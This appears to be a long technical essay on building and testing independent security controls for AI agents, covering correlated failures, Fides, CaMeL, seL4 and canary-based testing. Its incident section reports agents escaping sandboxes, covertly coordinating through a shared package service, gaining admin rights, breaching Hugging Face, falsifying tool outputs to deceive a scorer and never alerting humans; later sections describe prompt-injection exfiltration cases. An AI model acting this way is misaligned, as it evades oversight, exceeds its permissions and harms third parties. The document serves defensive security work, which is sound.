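The multiplication works only if the filters fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Let p(x) be the probability that the first control misses attack x, and q(x) the probability that the second does. If the outcomes for any given attack are otherwise unrelated, the share of attacks that both miss is the average of p(x)q(x), which equals

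joint miss rate = (mean of p × mean of q) + covariance of p and q.

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one control to catch also tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each control misses 1 per cent of routine attacks and 91 per cent of hard ones. Each control then misses 10 per cent of all attacks (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10), and 8.3 per cent of attacks get past both (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 0.083). The product of the means contributes only 1 percentage point of that 8.3 per cent, and the covariance contributes the other 7.3.

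An attacker who sends only hard attacks gets past both controls 83 per cent of the time (0.91²). Adding more controls with the same weakness helps little. With ten of them, 3.9 per cent of all attacks still get past every one. If the controls failed independently, only one in ten billion would.

A second control with different weaknesses is far more useful. Each candidate in this table misses 10 per cent of attacks overall:

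| Second control | Misses routine attacks | Misses hard attacks | Both controls miss, all attacks | Both controls miss, hard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as the first | 1% | 91% | 8.3% | 83% |
| Equally good at everything | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9.1% |
| Opposite weakness | 11% | 1% | 0.19% | 0.9% |

The three candidates look equally good on overall miss rate, so to choose between them, the owner has to run both controls on the same attacks and count how often both fail.

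Encoded secrets may be hard for the coding agent's defences to catch, since Singh and Srinivasa's payload check and leak detector both missed some of them. Giving the agent a made-up key works regardless of encoding, but it fails if somebody leaves a copy of the real key elsewhere in the repository.

Attackers can also create attacks that are hard for several layers to stop. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks optimised separately against a model and its guard could together get past both. The covariance between layers' failures, if measured on past attacks, may therefore be too low for future ones.

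### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. N-version programming runs several such versions on every input and uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested this hope in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it with AI.

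In Knight and Leveson's original experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and did not communicate. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

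Eckhardt and Lee gave a theoretical reason why separately developed versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Everyone starts from the same specification, and some inputs are harder than others or fall where the specification is unclear. If two versions come from the same kind of process, they have the same probability of failing on any given input, so the covariance of their failure probabilities equals the variance of the difficulty across inputs. That variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller argued that using different development methods could reduce these shared failures.

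Ron and colleagues replaced the students with 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 that the researchers expected from each program's own failure rate.

Two of the 15 conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs tested this by calculating the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary when the points lie almost in a line. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent products.

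Redundancy still reduced failures when the researchers formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Within each language, programs also failed together on exactly 419 inputs, so voting seems to have removed the isolated mistakes and left the shared one. An attacker who knew about the circles could always choose inputs that trigger the shared mistake.

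### Errors that language models share

A company might use several language models to review an agent's actions, hoping that one will catch problems another misses. Recent measurements suggest that the models would often miss the same problems.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting could not identify which model was right.

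Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3. Removing the questions whose answers might have been in the models' training data changed the models' correlations little.

Models from different companies may not fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection. It also reports that more accurate models tend to share more errors.

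In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. To measure correlation, they compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails 5 of 20 tests and another fails 4, one shared failure is expected by chance (5 × 4 / 20). On ordinary tests, 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 72 per cent did, and the average correlation was also stronger. This is a problem for security because attackers look for unusual inputs.

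The researchers also tried majority voting. Groups of five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a single model achieved only 24 per cent. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so asking one model to play five different reviewers would probably add little.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, the opposite of the 2025 result. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and either pattern may fail to hold for today's best models. None of this work tested models as security monitors, so the exact figures do not apply to that use.

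Monitors can also miss the same attack because they all lack the same evidence. In Pandey and colleagues' scheduling test, for example, more varied models would not have helped, because a monitor that receives one run at a time cannot compare it with other runs.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several of OpenAI's controls failed through one shared service. The company was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a target program. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity because they would have hidden the models' hacking ability.

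Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker directed them. OpenAI attributes their behaviour to attempts to cheat on the evaluation, and impossible tasks contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own investigation and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the second investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, under terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information.

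OpenAI meant to isolate each run from the others, but all the agents got software packages through the same internal service, Artifactory. In May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

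**Identity and authorisation.** Many runs used the same credential for the package service. Agents used it to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw, and on 26 June they combined it with a previously unknown flaw to become administrators. Heavy traffic brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the intrusion, rebuilt the service and removed the shared credential from new runs. By 8 July the agents had made a new message board by creating folders and writing messages in their names, which they could do because permission to fetch packages also let them create folders.

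**Network limits.** The network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet on 9 July. But the package service could reach the internet, and the agent exploited weaknesses in the service to send requests through it. Agents had first gained indirect access this way in May. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies this indirect access as a failure of complete mediation and least privilege, and the message board as a failure of information flow.

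**Integrity.** The package service also kept copies of container images (packaged programs ready to run). From 9 July, agents tried to make it store their own image under a trusted image's name, and they succeeded. A workload requesting the trusted image could then have run the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran it. Comparing the image's digest with an approved value would have revealed the substitution.

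On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a network port scan. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. An internal team had already noticed both message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The monitoring control therefore met its local guarantee, but the response did not prevent what followed.

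Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym, and they began to shut the evaluation down. The following day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in its own response, which helped the companies realise they were probably investigating the same intrusion.

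Meanwhile, agents had broken into part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

### Two accounts of the falsified records

Both investigations found that agents tried to falsify records of their work, apparently to deceive the automated scorer. The agents' written reasoning shows that many expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up such a check.

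The two accounts differ on whether the attempts succeeded. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found successful falsification in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7 per cent). In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the command never ran, and the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

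Both statements may be true. OpenAI may mean that no agent altered a log after the system had written it, and METR also found no successful case of that. The agents interfered earlier, when the tool returned its output, so the system accurately recorded a false result. It is also possible that OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR received. If they use the same logs, OpenAI's statement is hard to defend, because METR gives specific examples of false entries.

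The falsification that METR found consisted of small, obvious tests, and the transcripts still showed how it was set up. METR could not rule out better-hidden cases. Many transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because containers had been reset.

METR's analysis also had a shared weakness. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made its summaries too charitable. They didn't notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. An unrelated model would have reduced this risk, but the studies of shared errors suggest it would not have removed it.

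### The common causes

A common cause is one fault or dependency that makes several controls fail together. The incident had at least five:

| Common cause | What it weakened |
|---|---|
| One package service for all runs | Separation of runs, network limits, integrity of images |
| One credential for many runs | Identification of individual runs, limits on their authority |
| Secrets for several systems within reach of one intrusion | Access control, protection of the monitoring tool |
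| The decision to let the evaluation continue | The value of the June alert and of the controls that depended on a response |
| Agents built on the same few models | Any hope that one agent would stop or report another |

Requests through the package service were the hard attacks in the formula. In a test, the network controls might have stopped every direct connection and the sandboxes might have stopped every direct exchange between runs, but both were weak against anything that went through the service. Removing the shared credential in early July fixed one common cause of failure, but the package service remained another.

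The last row matters for any plan that relies on agents to monitor one another. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it was about six in a million. None did, which suggests that something made reporting very unlikely for all of them. The cause may have been their shared training or situation, since some wrote that they had no way to reach anyone.

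### OpenAI's call for independent controls

OpenAI concludes that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for prevention, detection and mitigation. This is the right lesson from the incident, and some of the planned changes address the common causes directly. For example, high-risk runs will have one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing shared services. It also plans to have its own models repeatedly test whether the important security properties still hold.

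Two layers can be separate pieces of software without being independent. If the same administrator account can change both, or both fetch their settings from one server, a single intrusion can defeat both. They can also share an assumption. Knight and Leveson's students wrote their programs separately and still made similar mistakes, and two teams of security engineers could likewise both assume that agents will use a package service only for packages.

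OpenAI also argues that, with independent controls, a group of agents would have to get past all of them at once. In July, the agents instead worked step by step and kept what they had gained. Agents based on another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access.

Two independent controls can protect much less when breaches last. Suppose that each control has a 1 per cent chance of being breached on any day. Over 100 days, the chance that both are breached on the same day is about 1 per cent. But if every breach lasts until the end of the period, the chance that both controls are breached by then is about 40 per cent. The company therefore also has to find breaches quickly, replace stolen credentials and delete whatever the attackers left behind.

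### What a replay of the incident can show

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The system examines both the agents' written reasoning and their actions. This kind of retrospective test can show that the monitor can detect the incident in the surviving records, and roughly when. The test is useful because a monitor that misses a known attack is unlikely to catch new ones.

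The result is much weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this one and so tested it on a known case. The result also means little without the number of false alarms. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. With 30,000 runs, even a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce 30 false alarms, and staff might start to ignore the alerts.

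The agents might also have behaved differently under the new system. METR found that they put much effort into falsifying their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and one agent's reasoning included the question of whether anyone logged its thoughts. A model that had learned to expect its reasoning to be read might write less openly. The replay cannot show whether this would happen, because it uses reasoning from agents that did not face this monitor.

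A replay also cannot show what people would have done with the alert. The June alert came two weeks before the breach, and the responders understood much of what was happening, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule might have made more difference in June than an earlier alarm, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

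## Stating and building a property of the whole system

Independent layers help only if someone has decided what they must achieve together. So far, the coding agent's owner has asked for secrecy and traceability in ordinary language, which is too imprecise to build or test against.

### The owner's wish as a formula

An exact version needs two kinds of event in a trace:

- decide(n, p, d, h, v, m) means that person p approved decision number n: to send a payload with digest h to destination d, under version v of the policy, from software with measurement m.
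- deliver(n, p, d, x, v, m) means that the bytes x left the company's systems for d under decision number n, in the name of p, while version v of the policy was in force and software with measurement m was running.

With H as the hash function, traceability becomes a condition that we can call Match:

For every event deliver(n, p, d, x, v, m), exactly one earlier event has the form decide(n, p, d, H(x), v, m), and no other delivery uses n.

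The digest and the number n rule out altered text and reused approvals, as they do in the linked audit record. Because of the policy version, Dana also has to approve a report again if the company corrects its policy after her first approval.

Match is a safety property, because the first delivery without a decision violates it. But it covers everything that leaves the company, including what the gate never receives. If an agent smuggles a key out through ping, Match is false even though the gate worked correctly.

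Secrecy is harder to pin down, because a payload can "contain" a key in several senses. Let k be the key, and suppose that nobody has authorised its release. The owner could demand any of these:

- No copy: x includes neither k itself nor k in any encoding on a fixed list.
- No labelled data: the system used no data with a "secret" label to compute x.
- No influence: for any two possible keys k and k′, with all other inputs the same, Pr(outsiders receive y | k) = Pr(outsiders receive y | k′) for every y.

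Friday's report fails all three tests if the list includes base64. An agent that hides bits of the key in its choice of bug statuses passes the first test and may pass the second, since it copies nothing, but it fails the third.

If Dana authorises a release, her decision must name the secret and the recipient, and the exception covers only those. For No influence, the decision must also state how much the recipient may learn.

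A company could satisfy every clause so far by switching the agent off. The owner therefore needs one more clause, requiring that every report Dana approves eventually arrives.

| Clause | Kind of property | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Safety | A gate that every delivery passes |
| No copy | Safety | The same gate, with a list of encodings |
| No labelled data | Safety, if the trace records labels | The gate, with correct label tracking |
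| No influence | Hyperproperty | The design, for example by keeping the key from the agent |
| Approved reports arrive | Liveness | No gate; it takes working machines and networks |

### Contracts between the controls

Suppose the company adds the Match rule and a filter for copies of the key to its gate, and changes nothing else. A contract states what a control guarantees and what it assumes. The controls' guarantees combine into one for the whole system only if something makes each assumption true.

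| Control and guarantee | Assumption | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: each request comes from the job that Dana scheduled | Only that job can use its credential | Integrity check, if the machine gives the credential only to measured software |
| Integrity: the job runs approved software | Nothing changes after the measurement | Repeated measurement, in part |
| Gate: it releases only payloads that satisfy Match and No copy | The principal and the measurement are correct | Identity and integrity |
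| | It can tell which decision numbers are still unused | Log |
| | Every delivery passes the gate | Nothing |
| | Its rules express the owner's wish | Nothing |
| Log: nobody can alter a record unnoticed, and every decision has one | The gate reports every decision | Gate |
| | Somebody outside holds a copy | Auditor |
| Monitor: every event that matches a rule raises an alert | The events arrive | Log, but only for events at the gate |
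| | Somebody responds in time | Staff on call |
| All five | No shared service connects what the design keeps apart | Nothing |

The gate's guarantee and the log's guarantee depend on each other. This circular dependence is harmless because both guarantees are safety properties, the log starts empty, and the gate records each number before it releases the payload. The problem is the three entries that read "Nothing".

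The gate acts only on requests it receives, so it cannot ensure that every delivery passes through it. The company also needs to isolate the agent's machine so that its only network route leads to the gate. This isolation has to block name lookups too, because ping leaked keys through them. Only the gate should hold the credential for the tracking service.

The agent still needs software packages. If it fetches them from a service that can also reach the internet, its isolation is incomplete, as OpenAI's was in July 2026. The company can instead load the packages before the run and disconnect the service, and it should also give the gate and the log separate administrators.

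**The wrong policy.** The filter would have caught Friday's base64, but it would miss an encoding that nobody had listed. The owner can avoid having to recognise the key at all by giving the agent a made-up one. The argument for the whole system is then short:

1. Suppose the tracking service receives the bytes x. Because of the isolation, they came through the gate.
2. The gate released them, so it had found a matching decision with an unused number. Match holds.
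3. Nothing that the agent read depended on the real key. If the approval and the gate do not depend on it either, a different key would have given every report the same probability. No influence holds.

Step 3 means the company should now remove its filter, which was useful in the old design but would weaken the new one. The filter looks for fragments of the real key, so it makes the gate's behaviour depend on the key. A hijacked agent could put a different guess in each report and learn from the refusals which fragments were right.

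### Five necessary controls that are not sufficient

Oswal and Cadeddu derive their own set of controls from five questions about an agent: whether it exists (discovery), what it is (identity), whether it may take a given action (governance), what happened (attestation, here a signed record of decisions) and what it is made of (supply chain). They argue that none of these controls can replace another. For example, an agent that never contacts the control system triggers no identity check, and without a policy, proving an agent's identity does not establish what it may do.

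This is a good argument that each of the five controls is necessary, but it doesn't show that together they are sufficient, and Oswal and Cadeddu don't claim they are. On Friday, the key leaked even though every question had a reassuring answer. Their governance step can examine the content of a request, but somebody still has to supply a rule about where that content came from.

Their experience also shows that a contract can look fulfilled when it isn't. One of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready, because the system treated the absence of errors as a sign of health. An entry such as "Log" in the table's last column is therefore a claim about a running component, and the company needs positive evidence for it.

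Meeting one clause can also make another harder to meet. A gate that refuses every request during a fault protects Match, but its outage then stops every agent. Signing each record before answering makes requests queue, while signing afterwards is faster but may let the agent act before the record is tamper-evident.

### The model as an untrusted program

The three-step argument does not depend on the model's intentions or abilities because, as in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the model is outside the trusted computing base. The reference monitor handles a forbidden request the same way whether an attacker, a mistake or a misaligned goal caused it.

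The paper examines eleven attacks on real products and finds a failure of information flow in all of them. In one, a hostile document planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the web address of an invisible image. This memory is a service shared between runs, so a contract table for that app would need a row for it.

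*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for three mechanisms: separation of instructions from data, sandboxes with verifiable policies, and control of information flow. It is a position paper and does not test a system of its own. Researchers have built and measured two systems, Fides and CaMeL.

### Fides: labels on data

A made-up key works only if the agent can do its job without the real one. If the agent needs the real key, the owner needs the label clause. Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, enforces a version of that clause.

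Fides gives each piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it is trustworthy. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dana another, only Ben and Carl may read a text that draws on both. A text counts as trusted only if all its sources do. Before each tool call, Fides can apply two rules:

- An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data.
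- Data may go only to recipients who are all allowed to read it.

A single untrusted page in the model's context makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. Fides therefore stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs information about the contents, it can query a second model, which has no tools, and limit the answer to yes or no. An attacker may be able to falsify that answer but can hardly fit an instruction into it.

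On Friday, Fides would have kept the build notes in a variable. The configuration file's label would not have listed the tracking service as a reader, so Fides would have blocked the agent from posting anything derived from the file there, in base64 or any other form.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office tasks and a set of planted attacks. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. Fides without its policy checks let through 21, and with them none. An ordinary agent with the same checks also let through none, so the checks provide the security. The variables win back some of the work that the checks would otherwise block:

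| Tasks completed without an attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks on, Fides led the ordinary agent by an average of 8 percentage points, and by 16 with the stronger model o1. The zero warrants some caution because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, and a real company has no list of the fields attackers will use.

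### CaMeL: the plan comes first

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both Fides and CaMeL as versions of the "Dual LLM" pattern, in which the model that plans never reads untrusted data. CaMeL is the stricter of the two. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete Python program before any tool returns a result. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check a policy at every tool call. Hostile text may influence which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

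CaMeL would also have needed a policy on the data to protect the key. The Friday program would read the repository, have the second model summarise it and post the summary. The contributor's note adds no step to this program, but it causes the second model to include the configuration file in the summary.

Control-flow integrity also fails to compose. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents ran the same programs as they would have without the attack. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats any request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model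 read the planted instruction and wrote an extra step that emailed the data out.

In the terms of the contract table, the messaging agent assumed that its instructions were trustworthy, but nothing ensured that they were. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this problem if one tool returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to pass results on. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses separate channels between agents for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data channel.

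They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, using a version of AgentDojo for several agents:

| Attacks that succeeded | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents exploited the boundary between them. The benchmark was too easy to be informative about GPT-5.5. The researchers switched off all data policies, so these figures measure hijacked actions but not data leaks through permitted actions.

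On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Most failures happened because the agent planned too early, on tasks where only the data could show that another step was needed. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was significantly slower than lighter defences because CaMeL writes whole programs, while other agents just choose a tool.

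Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can miss a dependency when a secret or untrusted condition decides that a step does *not* run. Unlike Multi-CaMeL, the original CaMeL also retried failed programs, and the pattern of failures could reveal information, much as refusals by the company's filter would.

### The precedent of seL4

CaMeL's interpreter and the company's isolation are ordinary software, and bugs in either would badly weaken the argument for the whole system. Operating-system researchers have shown how far proof can rule out such bugs. A separation kernel is a small core that divides one computer into partitions and lets them communicate only through configured channels. The best-studied example is seL4.

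In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the seL4 kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. Roughly, a partition's contents after any step can depend only on the partition itself, the scheduler and the partitions allowed to send to it. The proof assumes that all programs in the partitions are malicious and work together, which is also a sensible assumption to make about an AI model.

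Murray and colleagues proved this for an abstract specification and then carried the proof over to the code. As the parity example showed, a system can lose its secrecy when a new version settles a choice that the old one left open. They therefore removed from the specification every open choice that a program could observe. The work took about 51 person-months, in addition to about 25 person-years for the earlier proof that the code meets the specification.

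The proof also exposed assumptions that nobody had written down. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition could find out whether another partition still held a reference. The solution was a setup rule requiring a spare copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary, kept where no partition can delete it.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes systems engineers built on this kernel for a small drone and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. One requirement for the drone, that cryptographic keys must not leak, closely resembles the owner's. A single component holds the keys, and the kernel lets other components exchange messages with it but not read its memory. If that component behaves correctly, the keys are safe no matter how bad the camera software is. Professional attackers could have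 crashed or diverted the original helicopter in 2013, but in 2017 attackers with full control of the camera's partition could not break out of it in flight.

This is only partly verified composition. Theorems cover the kernel and much of the configuration, but the argument from there to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal. The method also works only for properties that the architecture can enforce with a few small trusted components.

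seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the mathematics leaves out, including about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware. Devices that access memory directly must be absent or well behaved, and the secrecy proof does not cover timing. These are the right places to look for trouble. seL4 reports no functional defects in verified code in more than 15 years, but small ones in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

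The coding agent's owner could put the harness and the gate in separate partitions, so that step 1 of the argument rests partly on a theorem. The model would have to run on another machine, because graphics processors access memory directly. The owner would then also need to trust the network between the machines, which the kernel's proof does not cover.

### Objections to the approach

The policy can be hard to write because owners say things like "do not share sensitive data", and no formal language has a symbol for "sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes to translate such sentences automatically and then verify that the sentence and the formal rule agree on every decision the system could face. It concedes that nobody can check this directly, because the sentence is ambiguous, so any automatic check will sometimes be wrong. This is less of a problem for the coding agent,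 because Match compares fields and needs no translation, and the company knows which file holds the key. It is a much bigger problem for the rest of the repository, where a comment might mention an unannounced product.

A related difficulty is that the owner thinks in terms of actions such as "post a status report", while the operating system handles files and network packets and does not identify any of them as a report. A rule about posting reports does not cover ping, and a rule about packets cannot distinguish a report from a leak. The redesign narrows this gap by giving the agent only one way to send data out, a request to post a given text to a given service. That suits a reporting job, but a general assistant that uses a command line, a browser and dozens of services has many ways to send data out.

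Labels tend to spread because a language model mixes everything it reads. For now, a careful system has to give each output the labels of all the inputs, so after a long session every sentence counts as secret. The variables in Fides delay this by keeping data out of the model's context, but they don't help when the model has to read the data, for example to find out why a configuration file is wrong. Researchers hope to measure how much each input influenced an output, but they have no reliable method yet.

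I think the most serious objection in practice is lost utility. Stronger models lose less, and a person can approve exceptions, but some of the blocked tasks are ones users want. Several banking tasks in AgentDojo ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how prompt injection works. A better model cannot remove that conflict. A valid signature shows only who wrote a file, so somebody still has to decide whose files the agent may obey.

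Finally, a capable model may attack the gate, the interpreter or the sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges this risk and argues that every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use, as a kernel must withstand a hostile program. It also argues that the July 2026 incident does not show containment to be hopeless in principle. The helicopter example supports this argument for small mechanisms. It gives little support for containment that relies on a large, general-purpose package service, which nobody has verified and which agents broke into.

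The paper adds that owners can tighten an explicit policy safely, because forbidding more actions never permits one that was forbidden before. This is true of Match and the other safety clauses, but not of No influence. As the company's filter showed, an extra rule that only refuses reports can reveal the key to an agent.

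## Testing the property without trusting the controls

The company can now argue that its redesigned coding agent is safe because everything leaves through one gate and the agent works with a made-up key. A customer whose data the real key protects may still doubt that the running system works this way. That doubt is reasonable, since Oswal and Cadeddu's verifier checked nothing. A tester can address it only with evidence that does not come from the controls.

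A system property is independently testable if someone who trusts none of the controls can find out whether it holds. The tester needs:

- a pass condition that both sides have written down before the test
- access to the configuration that the company actually runs, including its shared services
- a way to observe effects without relying on the controls' logs
- a stated attacker, with limits on what the attacker knows, can change and can spend
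- records that let another party repeat the test

Logs and self-reports are weak evidence of what an AI system did. After OpenAI's July incident, METR found falsified transcripts. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) evaluated AI systems that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a computer system. The AI systems reported 132 successes, but a manual audit confirmed only 69.

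To make a test repeatable, the tester has to fix its details in advance. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a manifest lists every planned run and its settings, and the order of the runs is stored before the experiment starts. If someone then changes the material, the software will not run it under the same name. Interrupted runs stay in the record instead of being silently rerun.

### A test for the coding agent

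The tester works on a copy of the company's system that has the same software, rules and package service but contains no real secrets. The main tool is a canary, a random string that the tester creates for one run and uses nowhere else, so if it turns up outside the copy, it came from that run.

The redesigned agent needs two canaries. The first replaces the real key and opens only a decoy database. The second replaces the made-up key in the configuration file. The tester then adds hostile build notes like those from the original Friday. If only the second canary leaks, the agent has followed the notes but secrecy has held. If the first leaks, secrecy has failed.

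The tester also runs two receiving servers, as Singh and Srinivasa did, one in place of the tracking service and one in place of an attacker's address. Both keep the exact bytes they receive. To check Match, the tester computes the digest of each delivery and looks for a decision with that digest in the gate's records. Starting from the records instead would miss any delivery the gate never recorded.

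The receipts cover only these two servers. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) adds records from the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs reach files and networks. It compares these records with the control's own and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. The paper lists 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect. By its analysis, five of them, including a background process that keeps running after the approved call has ended, bypass every design except enforcement in the kernel. The test runs exercised only four of the 15 paths, so much of this rests on analysis rather than measurement. Kernel records also lack the content of messages, so the tester still needs the receipts.

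Testing for no influence requires paired runs, because a single run cannot reveal a violation. The tester runs the system many times with each of two stand-ins for the real key, keeps everything else the same, and compares what outsiders receive. Suppose the company forgot to remove its old filter for fragments of the real key, and the hostile notes make the agent include a fragment of the first stand-in in its report. The gate blocks that report in the first set of runs and releases it in the second. A search for leaked keys would find nothing in either set, but the comparison shows that the key influences which reports arrive.

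| Clause | The system fails if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match | A delivery has no matching earlier decision, or two deliveries use the same number | Receipts and kernel records, compared with the gate's records |
| No copy | The stand-in for the real key appears in a delivery, plain or encoded | Receipts |
| No influence | Changing only the real key changes how likely outsiders are to receive something | Paired runs |
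| Approved reports arrive | An approved report has not arrived by an agreed deadline | Receipts |

If a receipt log is missing, the tester should count the run as missing evidence, not as safe. Singh and Srinivasa built this rule into their scoring. They point out that their method cannot rule out leaks through uninstrumented channels.

A system that blocks everything would pass the first three rows, so the tester also needs ordinary reporting tasks without an attack. Systems that complete the same number of tasks can fail the rest for different reasons. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's studies, each of the six set-ups completed 2 of 6 harmless runs by a strict standard, but some had refused requests while others had delivered reports with the wrong line breaks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the defended system's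 useful work with that of an undefended system, and counting how often the defended system asks a person for approval.

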